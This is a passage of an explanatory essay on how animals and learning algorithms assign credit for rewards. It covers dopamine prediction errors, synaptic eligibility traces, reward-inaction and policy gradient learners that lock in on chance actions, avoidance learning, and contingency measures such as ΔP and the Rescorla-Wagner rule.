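Dopamine is a chemical that certain cells deep in the brain release over wide areas. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used Schultz's recordings from monkeys to argue that these cells signal the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey got unexpected juice. Once a cue had regularly come before the juice, the cells fired at the cue and hardly responded to the juice. If the cue came and the juice didn't, their firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due.

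The formula gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 1, unexpected juice gives an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. After training, the cue raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error at the cue is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$. The error is then $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ if the juice arrives and $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ if it doesn't.

A dopamine burst at the cue can therefore reinforce whatever action came before the cue, much as the feeder's click reinforced the press. It can also reinforce an irrelevant action. If the monkey happened to blink just before an unpredicted cue, the burst follows the blink as closely as it would follow a useful action.

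The prediction error does not determine which of the brain's connections should change. Dopamine reaches many of them at once, and most did not contribute to the reward. *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* points out that giving all of them the same credit would make learning very inefficient. So each connection needs some local record of whether it was recently active.

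### The window at the synapse

Gerstner and colleagues describe how such a record could work. A synapse, the contact between two nerve cells, has a strength $w$ and a temporary flag $e$, which is the eligibility trace. The flag goes up when the sending cell and the receiving cell are active together, and then it fades. The strength changes only if a third signal, such as dopamine, arrives before the flag is gone:

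$$\frac{de}{dt} = \eta\, f(x)\,g(y) - \frac{e}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = e\,M(t).$$

Here $x$ and $y$ describe the activity of the sending and receiving cells, $f$ and $g$ convert that activity into an effect on the flag, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. $M$ is the third signal. For learning from reward, Gerstner and colleagues define it as the reward minus the expected reward. If $M$ is negative, the synapse gets weaker. The constant $\tau$ sets how fast the flag fades. With $\tau$ at one second, 37 percent of the flag is left after one second and about 2 percent after four.

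They illustrate the choice of $\tau$ with a baby reaching for a bottle. Each attempt takes about a second, and only the third succeeds. If the flag lasts much less than a second, it disappears before the milk arrives and the baby learns nothing. If it lasts much longer, the two failed attempts get nearly as much credit as the successful one. Theorists used arguments like this to predict that the flag for simple actions should last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds.

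For a long time there was little evidence on how long the flag lasts. Yagishita and colleagues (2014) measured the timing in slices of mouse brain, using cells from the nucleus accumbens, a region important for learning from reward. They used a laser to release the transmitter glutamate at a single spine, one of the tiny bumps where a cell receives its inputs. Ten milliseconds later, they made the receiving cell fire three times. They repeated this pairing ten times in a second, and used light to trigger a burst of dopamine at a chosen moment. After 15 rounds, they checked whether the spine had grown, which normally means a stronger connection.

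Dopamine promoted spine growth only if it came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the pairing began. In Yagishita's thesis, growth was greatest at a delay of 0.6 seconds, and the effect had faded by five seconds. Dopamine one second before the pairing did not promote growth. The edges of the window are uncertain, because only the delays of 0.6 and 1 second differed clearly from pairing without dopamine. Neighboring spines did not grow, even though the dopamine reached them too.

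The thesis also explains how cells can detect such short intervals with slow chemistry. When the cell fires, calcium primes an enzyme. If dopamine arrives soon afterward, the enzyme makes enough of a messenger molecule, cyclic AMP, to start the next reaction. If dopamine arrives first or much too late, other enzymes clear the messenger before it can build up. This reaction spreads well beyond the active spine, so it is the recent glutamate at that spine that singles out the connection.

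*A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning* (Shindou et al., 2018) objects that the dopamine came during the pairing, not after it. If so, the experiment would not show a trace that outlasts the activity, and a learner needs such a trace when rewards come late. The objection holds for the best delay, 0.6 seconds, because the pairing lasted a full second. But dopamine delivered at one second, just as the pairing ended, still worked.

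In their own experiment, Shindou and colleagues made each pairing much briefer, with one input and three spikes. They released dopamine two seconds before the pairing, during it, or two or four seconds after it. Without dopamine, the pairing weakened the connection by about a third. Only dopamine released two seconds after the pairing canceled that weakening. When they blocked the weakening with a drug, dopamine at the same delay strengthened the connection by 27 percent on average, and no other timing had a reliable effect.

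This is more direct evidence for a trace that outlasts the activity, but the groups were small. With the drug, each timing had four to seven cells. The paper reports a p-value of 0.009 for the 27 percent increase, but the test statistic beside it ($t = 2.16$ with 12 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. The evidence for the canceled weakening is stronger. Surprisingly, dopamine released at the same moment as the pairing did nothing, though a simple fading trace would be strongest right away. The brain's trace may need a moment to build up.

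Other parts of the brain have different time windows. Gerstner and colleagues review an experiment on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in which noradrenaline could strengthen a connection if it came within five seconds of the activity, but not after ten. Serotonin could weaken a connection if it came within 2.5 seconds, but not after five. In the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, dopamine still had an effect when it came a minute late. Shindou and colleagues doubt that this last effect depends on a true eligibility trace, because the experimenters had to keep stimulating the synapse while they applied the dopamine. If the other results hold up, no single decay factor fits the whole brain, and strengthening and weakening may even have different time limits.

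### Mice that triggered their own dopamine

In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) tested how a window of this kind affects the behaviour of freely moving mice, which experiments on slices can't show. Each mouse wore a small motion sensor, and software sorted its spontaneous movements into just over 30 types, which the researchers call actions. They picked one action as the target, and whenever the mouse performed it, a laser stimulated the mouse's dopamine cells for 0.6 seconds. This released about as much dopamine as a taste of sugar does in a hungry mouse. There was no lever to find and no food to eat, so the researchers could see how credit spread over everything the mouse did.

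Fifteen mice had dopamine cells that responded to the laser, and ten control mice did not. Over three days of sessions lasting 60 to 90 minutes, the target action became more frequent only in the first group. The change was detectable after 10 to 15 stimulations.

At first, the mice performed the target action and similar actions more often, and very different actions less often. With more stimulation, most moderately similar actions either kept some of their gain or rose for a while and then fell back. By the end, the target was the most common action, and the less another action resembled the target, the rarer it had become.

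Tang and colleagues found only about one misidentified movement in 98,000 triggers, so the extra actions had not been triggering dopamine by mistake. They suggest that similar movements use overlapping groups of cells, which would mean that dopamine strengthening the connections for one movement also strengthens some of the connections for the other. If so, an action can wrongly get credit because it resembles the one that triggered the dopamine, even if the animal hasn't done it recently.

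Timing had a separate effect. The researchers looked at which transitions between actions tended to occur shortly before, during or after the target action in ordinary behavior. Early in training, transitions from the 1.2 seconds before the stimulation and those during it became more frequent, but those that usually came afterward did not. An action's similarity to the target and how closely it usually preceded the target together predicted the change in its frequency better than either did alone. Like the hypothetical rat's scratching, movements became more frequent because they happened to come just before the dopamine.

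The mice eventually corrected most of these errors while the dopamine continued to depend on the target action. When the researchers made a different action trigger the laser, the mice took up the new action and did the old one no more than they had before training. When the researchers then delivered the same average number of stimulations at random times, the new action declined, and it recovered once the stimulations depended on it again. Similarly, free food did not keep Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons pecking the wall or turning in circles.

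In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues gave a mouse dopamine for one action only if it had done another action earlier, with any amount of time and any other behavior allowed in between. Fourteen of 15 mice learned the sequence. Mice that naturally did the two actions close together learned quickly, while those with long gaps took more sessions and tended to improve suddenly once the typical gap fell below about two to four seconds.

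The slow mice learned the sequence from the end. They first narrowed their behavior to the second action, which came right before the dopamine stimulation. They began to prefer the first action over similar movements only after the gaps between the two actions had shortened, so that the first action more often fell within the last few seconds before the stimulation. A short window was therefore enough for the mice to learn that an earlier action mattered, but they had to shorten the delay between that action and the reward first.

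Tang and colleagues note that a mouse in an empty arena does less than it would in the wild, and that laser stimulation differs from a natural reward. In a richer setting, more unrelated actions would occur close to the reward, and credit might take longer to narrow to the action that caused it. The experimenters also knew which mice were in which group, although a computer controlled the stimulation.

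### Gaps longer than the window

Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, also describe the synaptic window for this kind of learning as only a few seconds. A window that short doesn't explain how Lattal and Gleeson's animals learned across a 30-second delay. Tang's slow mice could shorten the gap between their two actions, but a rat can't shorten a feeder's fixed delay. Some trace of the press has to last until the pellet comes, or the rat has to recover it afterward.

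Short-term memory may help explain how delay affects learning. Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, built a network model of classical conditioning in which a separate memory circuit keeps a noisy copy of a cue after the cue has ended. The copy lasted several seconds before it degraded much. The model had to learn 16 pairs of cues and outcomes. After 500 trials, or about 32 per pair, it had learned them all when the gap between cue and outcome was short but struggled when the gap was longer. Vafidis and Rangel note that animals show the same decline with longer gaps.

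Memory of this kind could bridge a half-minute delay if an animal kept renewing it, for example by staying near the lever. In people, a plan that stays in mind until the reward arrives might get the credit directly. In a rival theory, the brain starts from the reward and searches backward for its cause. Memory doesn't remove the risk of error, though. A rat that remembers pressing the lever may also remember scratching its ear, and dopamine that arrives while both memories are active could strengthen either one.

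## How a chance pairing becomes a lasting habit or avoidance

Learners often credit the wrong action for a while and then correct themselves, as Tang's mice did. The mistake lasts only if the learner stops getting evidence against it. A learner may repeat a favored action so often that it hardly tries anything else. Or it may avoid an action it wrongly blames, and so never find out that the action was harmless.

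### A rule that learns only from reward

The linear reward-inaction rule is a very simple model of the loop that Skinner proposed. The learner has two actions, A and B, and chooses A with probability $p$. If a reward follows, the probability of the chosen action moves a fraction $a$ of the way to 1. If no reward follows, nothing changes. A reward therefore changes $p$ like this:

$$p \leftarrow p + a(1-p)\ \text{ after A}, \qquad p \leftarrow p - ap\ \text{ after B}.$$

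Suppose that the reward is response-independent and arrives with probability $q$ on every trial. Let $a$ be 0.1 and let $p$ start at 0.5. If the learner chooses A and gets a reward, $p$ rises to 0.55. The learner now favors A slightly, so we might expect $p$ to keep rising. But another reward after A would raise $p$ by only 0.045, while a reward after B would lower it by 0.055. The increases are more frequent and the decreases are larger, and on average they cancel exactly:

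$$E[\Delta p] = q\,[\,p \cdot a(1-p) - (1-p)\cdot ap\,] = 0.$$

The average over many learners therefore stays at 0.5, but every reward moves an individual learner's $p$ up or down, so learners that began alike drift apart. A learner whose $p$ gets close to 0 or 1 then tends to stay there. At $p = 0.99$, it chooses B about once in a hundred trials, so it rarely has a chance to credit B with a reward.

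The product $p(1-p)$ measures how undecided a learner is. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, and close to zero when the learner almost always chooses the same action. Write $p'$ for the probability after one more trial. Since the expected change is zero, the expected value of $p'^2$ is $p^2$ plus the expected squared change:

$$E[p'^2] = p^2 + q\,[\,p\,a^2(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,a^2p^2\,] = p^2 + qa^2\,p(1-p).$$

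Subtracting this from $E[p'] = p$ gives

$$E[p'(1-p')] = (1 - qa^2)\,p(1-p).$$

So the expected indecision shrinks by the same factor on every trial. With $a = 0.1$ and $q = 1$, the factor is 0.99, and the expected indecision falls tenfold in about 230 trials. After 460 trials it has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.0025, so at most about 5 percent of learners can still have a $p$ between 0.05 and 0.95. The others choose one action at least 95 percent of the time, although neither action ever earned anything.

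Because the average change in $p$ is zero, a learner's chance of settling on A equals its starting value of $p$. In the end $p$ is practically 0 or 1 for every learner, so the average of $p$ is the share of learners that settled on A, and that average has not changed since the start. A learner that initially chooses A 30 percent of the time therefore has a 30 percent chance of settling on it.

A lower learning rate only delays this. The tenfold fall takes about 23,000 trials with $a = 0.01$ and eight with $a = 0.5$. At the higher rate, many learners never try the other action. If a learner starts with A and gets a reward every time, its probability of choosing A rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on. The chance that a learner chooses A on every trial, including the first, is the product of these numbers, about 0.29. The same holds for B, so about 58 percent of learners never switch from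 their first action.

### What the rule gets right about animals

Engineers who study simple update rules of this kind call them learning automata, and psychologists used the same rule as a model of animals choosing between two sides of a maze. Norman (1968), in *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers*, proved that a learner following it always ends up with one action. When both actions earn reward equally often, each wins with its starting probability. Norman also worked out how often such a learner switches between the two actions:

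$$\frac{2(1-aq)}{qa^2}\,p(1-p).$$

The learner with $a = 0.1$, $q = 1$ and no initial preference switches an average of 45 times and then never switches again.

Norman was mainly interested in cases where one action is better, and a low learning rate does help in those cases. Suppose A earns a reward 40 percent of the time and B 80 percent, and the learner starts with no preference. By Norman's bounds, the chance of settling on A is between 17 and 22 percent when the learning rate $a$ is 0.5, and below 0.2 percent when $a$ is 0.1. A slow learner collects many rewards before it commits, so the difference in reward rates has more time to affect its choice.

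In one maze experiment that Norman discusses, a few more real rats than simulated ones settled on the worse side. The simulated rats all started without a preference. Norman points out that if the real rats started with various preferences, that alone could explain the difference. A rat that already leans toward the worse side is much more likely to get stuck there, and the lower risk for rats that lean the other way only partly offsets this.

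The rule predicts that free food will make an animal settle permanently on whichever action luck favors, but this didn't happen in most of the pigeon experiments. The derivation shows that strengthening alone is enough to turn luck into a habit. Real animals also do things that the rule leaves out and that probably matter. Under the rule, unrewarded repetitions don't weaken an action, the learner never comes to expect food from the chamber itself, and food doesn't trigger any inherited behavior.

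The learner also gets no information about the action it didn't choose. In some maze experiments, though, a rat that picked the empty side could go back and collect the food on the other side. Norman shows that if this has the same effect as finding the food at once, the linear model predicts that the rat will come to choose each side about as often as food appears there. The rat doesn't settle permanently on one side, because it still learns from food on the side it didn't choose.

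### Programs that commit too early

Policy gradient methods adjust an agent's policy directly, making an action more likely if its reward exceeds the baseline. In 2020 and 2021, two groups of researchers showed that some of these methods can also get stuck on an action because of early luck.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, gave a program two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. They trained it with the natural policy gradient, which makes larger updates for actions the program was less likely to choose. They set the baseline at −1, so even the zero-reward action scored one point above the baseline and became more likely whenever the program tried it. They ran 100 programs for 200 steps at each of three learning rates. At the lowest rate, 5 percent settled on the zero-reward action, and at the higher rates 14 and 22 percent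 did.

One action really was better than the other, and most of these programs learned to choose it. The rest happened to choose the worthless action several times early on, and soon became too unlikely to try the better one. Chung and colleagues prove that with any fixed negative baseline, the program has some chance of choosing the worse action forever.

The problem also occurred with a more sensible baseline than −1, which is an odd choice when the rewards are 0 and 1. Chung and colleagues tested the baseline that minimizes random variation in the updates, using a task whose three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and some runs still settled on the action that gave 0.7. None of the runs they plotted got stuck when the baseline was the program's own expected reward, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later gave theoretical support for that choice.

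Something similar happened in a small maze of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With the lowest baseline, the program settled on a way of moving that reached none of the goals.

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) asked how fast a program can commit to an action without risking getting stuck on an inferior one. They considered a program that has chosen the same action $t$ times in a row and the chance that it will try something else next. If that chance falls like $1/t$, the program will eventually try another action, because the chances over all future trials add up without limit, as in $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$. If the chance falls like $1/t^2$, the sum is finite and the program may never try another action. Mei and colleagues call the exponent on $t$ the committal rate, and they prove that a program can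 be sure of finding the best action only if this rate is at most 1 for every inferior action.

The ordinary policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Under the natural policy gradient, the chance of trying something else falls exponentially, which is faster than any power of $1/t$. That chance also falls exponentially under reward-inaction, where each reward multiplies it by $1-a$. Mei and colleagues show that a program without outside information about which action is best can either be certain of eventually reaching the best action, with its remaining error shrinking no faster than $1/t$, or learn faster and risk settling on the wrong action.

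They suggest that this explains why TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms related to the natural policy gradient, can succeed or fail depending on the random numbers they start with. They propose running the program several times and keeping the best result. If 22 percent of runs fail, as in the worst case that Chung and colleagues tested, three independent runs will all fail about 1 percent of the time. However, the proofs cover only cases where each action's reward is always the same, and Mei and colleagues leave open what happens when the usual safeguards of practical algorithms are added. The results also have little direct bearing on language models that receive random rewards, which start from a policy that already strongly favors some actions.

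### Actions that a learner stops trying

A learner tends to repeat an action after a reward, which gives it more evidence about that action, but after a punishment it tends to stop taking the action and so learns nothing more about it.

Suppose a risky action pays +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, so it is worth 0.4 on average. The alternative always pays 0. Each learner starts with the risky action and switches to the alternative once the risky action's average payoff so far drops below zero. For 20 percent of learners, the first trial is a loss, which makes the average −2. Another 16 percent win and then lose, which makes the average −0.5. So 36 percent of learners abandon the better action within two trials.

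More of them give up later. Let $h(s)$ be the chance that a learner never gives up when its payoffs so far add up to $s$. As long as $s$ isn't negative,

$$h(s) = 0.8\,h(s+1) + 0.2\,h(s-2),$$

with $h(s) = 0$ for any negative total and $h(s)$ approaching 1 for large ones. Solving this gives $h(0) = 0.5$. Half of all learners therefore end up with the alternative, which costs them 0.4 per trial for as long as they go on.

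If the signs are reversed, so that the action yields −1 with probability 0.8 and +2 with probability 0.2, some learners start with a lucky win and overrate the action. But this leads them to keep choosing it, and the losses that follow correct the error. Every learner eventually gives up this bad action, after an average of two and a half trials, whereas half of the learners permanently rejected the good one.

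Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March explore whether learning could explain why some people and organizations seem to dislike risk and change, which we usually attribute to temperament or culture. For example, a manager may be cautious only because their first few risks went badly.

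Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that still choose an option they think is inferior, but less often. Suppose an action pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. A learner tries it once, then three more times if it wins but only once more if it loses. Because the later trials average zero, the learner's estimate averages +0.25 after a first win and −0.5 after a first loss. Across many learners, the average estimate is therefore −0.125, although the action's true value is zero. Denrell's list of follow-up papers, *Hot Stove Effect*, includes one on how people form impressions of each other. If a new colleague is rude on the first day, for example, we may avoid them and never learn that they were having a bad morning.

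In these examples the action did produce the bad outcomes, and the learner was only unlucky. Blaming the wrong action has the same effect on what the learner does next. Someone who gave up oysters after blaming them for a stomach virus underestimates oysters, and could correct that only by eating more of them.

### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

In the 1950s, Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne taught dogs to jump over a barrier when a light warned of an electric shock. In a related experiment with Leon Kamin, the warning was a buzzer. Once the dogs had learned to jump, the researchers turned the shock off for good but kept sounding the buzzer, a procedure that normally makes fear fade. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reports that the dogs went on jumping at the buzzer long afterward.

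At first, the dogs were right to jump, because jumping prevented the shock. After the shock was turned off, they still credited jumping for their safety, even though they would have been safe without it. A dog that expects to be safe after jumping, and is safe, has no prediction error to learn from.

*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes a purer case of misassigned credit. Rodents first received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light came on. Then the barrier confining them became passable, and the shocks stopped at the same moment. The animals jumped faster and faster over the next 20 trials, although jumping had never prevented a shock. They kept jumping for many more trials, but by about trial 270 they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. The paper's model includes a small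 penalty for each jump, which gives the animal some reason to stay if it begins to doubt that a shock is coming.

The psychologist Orval Mowrer explained lasting avoidance differently. In his two-factor theory, the animal first learns to fear the warning signal, and then any action that gets it away from the signal brings relief. The relief rewards the action every time, with or without a shock. Krypotos and colleagues object that Solomon's dogs kept jumping even after treatment that should have removed their fear. The dogs' behavior is also a problem for the idea that avoiders only lack evidence, because they had heard the buzzer many times without a shock. Lack of evidence can explain why a belief in a false danger persists, but apparently an animal may have the evidence and still not change what it does.

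Avoidance may last partly because it often takes little effort. In the experiment behind *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, the color of a lamp in a picture signaled a coming shock, and people could avoid the shock by clicking a button. The clicking was resistant to a procedure meant to extinguish their fear. Clicking takes almost no effort, so someone who is nearly sure that the lamp is harmless may still click just in case. The paper compares this to people with anxiety who carry pills wherever they go. If nothing bad happens, they may credit the pills.

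A history of avoidance doesn't seem to impair rats' ability to learn that a warning signal is no longer followed by shocks. In three experiments, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* compared rats that had been able to avoid shocks with partner rats that hadn't. When the signal came without shocks over two to four days, both groups lost their fear to a similar degree. On the first day of one experiment, the avoiders were more hesitant to press a lever for food, but the difference didn't last.

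Learners can also come to avoid things that have never hurt them. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to sort eight arbitrary stimuli into two categories, and the experimenters then paired one stimulus with shock. People learned to press a button to avoid the shock, and they also pressed it for other members of the same category, which had never come with a shock. Someone who always presses the button for those stimuli won't find out that it is unnecessary.

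People may be more confident in a useless precaution when there is little to prevent. Ingvarsson and Fernandez review two experiments in which people tried to keep the word "good" on a computer screen or to stop "bad" from appearing. Nothing they did affected when the words appeared. People who saw "bad" only every six minutes, or never, were the most confident that they had found a way to control the screen. This result is based on self-reports, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that it doesn't show whether people's behavior changed.

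### What exposes each mistake

An agent can go on favoring the wrong action indefinitely if doing so does no harm. A gambler who wears a lucky shirt loses no money by wearing it, and he keeps crediting it with wins that would have come anyway. If he starts betting more because he is wearing it, his losses give him evidence against it. Even a harmful habit can persist, though. The programs that got stuck in Chung's experiment earned one point less than they could have on every step, but the low baseline meant that a payoff of zero counted as better than expected, so they received no signal to change.

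A learner normally discovers that a danger is false only by trying the action again, unless the punishment keeps arriving whatever the learner does. If a rat blames a lever for shocks that really come at random, it will soon get a shock in the far corner, and the corner will start to seem dangerous too. A stomach virus that strikes only once doesn't correct the learner's mistake in this way, because the illness doesn't recur after other actions.

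Learners can protect themselves by exploring, which means sometimes choosing an action that looks worse in order to learn about it. The learner that lost 2 on its first try of the good action needs an average of five more tries to bring its total back to zero. If it never explores, it won't make those tries. If it tries the action once in every 20 trials, it will need about 100 trials. It may then have another unlucky streak and give up again, but it can recover from any streak as long as it keeps exploring.

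*Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* modifies the reward-inaction rule to keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Suppose rewards move $p$ toward 0.99 or 0.01 instead of 1 or 0. If every trial is rewarded whatever the learner does and $a = 0.1$, the learner will still have a strong favorite most of the time, but the favorite can change over hundreds of trials. The learner keeps trying the alternative occasionally, so it can respond if the alternative starts to bring more reward, though it still doesn't learn that its favorite is useless.

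Chung and colleagues prove a similar result for the natural policy gradient. The program will find the best action with any fixed baseline, even when the rewards are noisy, if it tries every action often enough and corrects for having picked some of them more often than its policy would. Exploration can shrink over time, but the probability of the rarest action has to fall more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, which is 1 percent after 10,000 trials.

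Learners can also start out optimistic. If the learner in the gambling example begins as though it had already won four times, the chance that it ever abandons the good action drops from 50 percent to 9 percent. But it also takes longer to abandon the bad action, an average of 12.5 trials instead of 2.5. When a mistake could be fatal, such as eating a poisonous mushroom, a learner is probably better off wrongly avoiding some safe things.

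In exposure therapy, a therapist has an anxious patient repeatedly face a feared situation they have been avoiding, without running away, so that they can find out what happens. Therapists have traditionally told patients to stay until their fear subsides, because two-factor theory implies that the relief of leaving early would reward the escape. But Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about as much if they left while still very afraid.

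## How learners tell a cause from a coincidence

To tell a cause from a coincidence, a learner has to compare how often an outcome follows an action with how often it occurs without the action. A patient who always leaves when a spider appears can't make this comparison, because they never see what happens when they stay. Exposure therapy lets them find out by having them stay.

### Measuring contingency

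The usual measure of contingency, called ΔP, subtracts one probability from the other:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{action}) - P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{no action}).$$

Suppose the gambler with the lucky shirt has won on 10 of the 40 nights he wore it and on 15 of the 60 nights he didn't. His probability of winning is 0.25 in both cases, so ΔP, the difference between the two, is zero. But if the ten wins in the shirt are what he remembers, the shirt will seem to work.

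A positive ΔP doesn't prove that the action works. Suppose a feeder hums half the time. It drops a pellet in 80 percent of the humming minutes and 20 percent of the silent ones, whatever the rat does. The rat presses a lever in 90 percent of the humming minutes and 10 percent of the silent ones. Pellets then come in 74 percent of the minutes with a press and 26 percent of the minutes without one, so ΔP is 0.48 even though the lever does nothing. Among only the humming minutes, or only the silent ones, ΔP is zero. The rat can avoid the mistake by comparing humming and silent minutes separately, or by pressing at random regardless of the hum.

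### Equal shocks with and without a tone

To show that an animal has connected a tone with a shock, experimenters need to compare it with an animal that hasn't. For this comparison, they often used animals that got tones and shocks that never came close together. In *Pavlovian conditioning and its proper control procedures* (1967), Rescorla objected that these animals could learn to treat the tone as a signal of safety, because a shock never came soon after it. He proposed delivering the tones and shocks independently, so that they would sometimes coincide by chance.

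Rescorla (1968) used this comparison with 24 rats in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS in Fear Conditioning*. The cue, or conditioned stimulus (CS), was a two-minute tone. The rats first learned to press a lever for food. Rescorla then removed the levers and played the tone 12 times in each of five daily two-hour sessions. Eight rats got 12 shocks per session at random times, so a shock was as likely during the tone as at any other time. Another eight had the same schedule, but Rescorla left out every shock that would have fallen outside a tone, which left an average of 2.4 per session. The last eight also got 2.4 shocks per session, but at random times.

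Rescorla then put the levers back and played the tone without shocks while the rats pressed for food. A frightened rat stops pressing. The tone sharply reduced pressing in the rats that had been shocked only during tones and had little effect on the other two groups. The rats with 12 random shocks had received as many shocks during the tone as the frightened rats, so the number of pairings can't explain the difference.

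A second experiment, with 80 rats, varied the probability of shock both with and without the tone. When the two probabilities were equal, the rats showed little or no fear of the tone, whether the probability was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 per two minutes. Rats whose probability of shock was 0.1 during the tone and zero otherwise feared the tone much more than rats whose probability was 0.4 throughout, even though they had received far fewer shocks during it.

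These results are good evidence that rats respond to something like ΔP, but they don't show how rats calculate it. To calculate ΔP, a rat would have to divide the time without a tone into occasions, and the result depends on how long each occasion is. For the rats in the first experiment that were shocked only during tones, ΔP is about 0.2 if an occasion lasts two minutes and about 0.002 if it lasts one second. In *Robert Rescorla*, Gallistel (2021) writes that Rescorla never found a function that turned the probabilities into a contingency.

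### Blocking

Around the same time, the psychologist Leon Kamin found that a rat may learn almost nothing about a cue that reliably comes before a shock if another cue already predicts the shock. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967), one group of rats had 16 trials in which a noise came before a shock, then eight in which the noise and a light came on together before the shock. Another group had only the eight trials with both cues. Kamin then tested the light alone. He measured fear with a ratio that is 0 if the rat stops pressing for food during the cue and 0.5 if the cue makes no difference.

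The rats that had only the combined trials were very afraid of the light, with a ratio of 0.05. The rats that already knew about the noise had a ratio of 0.45, about the same as rats that had never seen the light followed by a shock (0.44). Kamin called this blocking, because learning about the noise first had kept the rats from learning about the light.

Kamin first suspected that the blocked rats didn't notice the light. But of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 became less afraid when the light was first added and only 17 became more afraid, so most had noticed something new. When Kamin stopped giving shocks after the noise and light together, the rats started to treat the combination differently from the noise alone after a single trial.

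Kamin concluded that a shock produces learning only if it surprises the animal. A rat that has learned that the noise predicts the shock already expects it, so the rat doesn't learn to associate the light with the shock. To test this, he raised the shock from one to four milliamps when he introduced the light. The rats now learned to fear the light, with a ratio of 0.14. Rats that got the stronger shock from the start still showed blocking, so the increase in the shock caused the learning.

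In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rats and mice in which they failed to find blocking, an effect Kamin had thought was robust and easy to reproduce. Blocking probably depends on details of the procedure that researchers don't yet understand.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea about surprise into an equation. Each cue has a strength $V$, which is how much it contributes to the prediction of reward. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

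$$\Delta V = \alpha\,\Big(\lambda - \sum V\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 if the reward came and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the sum covers all the cues that were present. The term in brackets is a prediction error, similar to the one in temporal-difference learning but without the timing, and all the cues on a trial share it. If the noise already has a strength of 1 when the light is added, the error is $1-(1+0)=0$, so the light gains no strength. A stronger shock would raise $\lambda$ above 1, and the light would gain strength.

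*The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) explains that the rule treats the place where the animal learns as another cue. The chamber therefore becomes associated with shocks that come without the tone, just as it did with pellets that came without a press. The rule can produce Rescorla's results without the rat calculating any probabilities.

The chamber gains this credit gradually, and in the meantime an irrelevant cue can gain some too. Suppose reward comes with probability 0.5 on every trial, and an irrelevant cue is present on every other trial, starting with the first. Let the learning rate be 0.2 and both strengths start at zero. Replacing $\lambda$ with 0.5 gives the average strengths over many learners.

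On the first trial, the error is 0.5, so the strengths of the cue and the background both rise to 0.1. On the second, only the background is present, so the error is 0.4 and the background's strength rises to 0.18. On the third, the two strengths add up to 0.28, so the error is 0.22 and each gains 0.044. The table shows the strengths over more trials.

| After trial | Cue | Background |
|---|---|---|
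| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 49 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The cue's strength peaks at about 0.16 on trial 7. The background keeps gaining strength when the cue is absent, so on later trials with the cue, their combined prediction exceeds 0.5. The error is then negative, and the cue gradually loses the strength it wrongly gained. This temporary false association follows from the rule itself and doesn't require an unlucky run of rewards.

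Luck makes individual learners worse than the average. Each reward either comes or doesn't, so a learner's cue strength keeps moving up and down. In this example, it eventually varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is as large as the peak of the average. With a learning rate of 0.02, the standard deviation would be only about 0.05. But the average would still rise to about 0.14, reaching it after around 85 trials, and would then fade much more slowly.

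### Evidence for a temporary association

Rescorla's rats could have formed a temporary association of this kind that he missed, because he tested them only after five days of training. In *Excitatory and inhibitory consequences of explicitly unpaired and truly random conditioning procedures*, Cunningham, Fitzgerald and Francisco (1977) measured rats' heart rates during training, as they played a tone 90 times and gave shocks at random. The rats' hearts slowed at the tone, as they do when a tone predicts a shock, and this response shrank over the trials. The researchers also cite experiments in which a random cue made rats afraid, apparently because it had coincided with a shock early in the series.

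This fits the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but there are other explanations. The rats' hearts had already slowed at the tones before any shocks. The rats had also just learned that a different tone predicted a shock, so they may have confused the two tones. Shocks can also make an animal jumpy. Kremer's master's thesis (1968) describes a 1934 experiment in which goldfish, after several shocks, reacted to a harmless stimulus much as they did to the shock, although the two had never been paired.

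### Advantage as a test of contingency

In reinforcement learning, the advantage makes nearly the same comparison as ΔP. Suppose a rat either presses a lever or doesn't, that it presses with probability $p$, and that it then gets a reward of 1 or 0. Let $Q_1$ be the average reward after pressing and $Q_0$ the average reward otherwise. The baseline is

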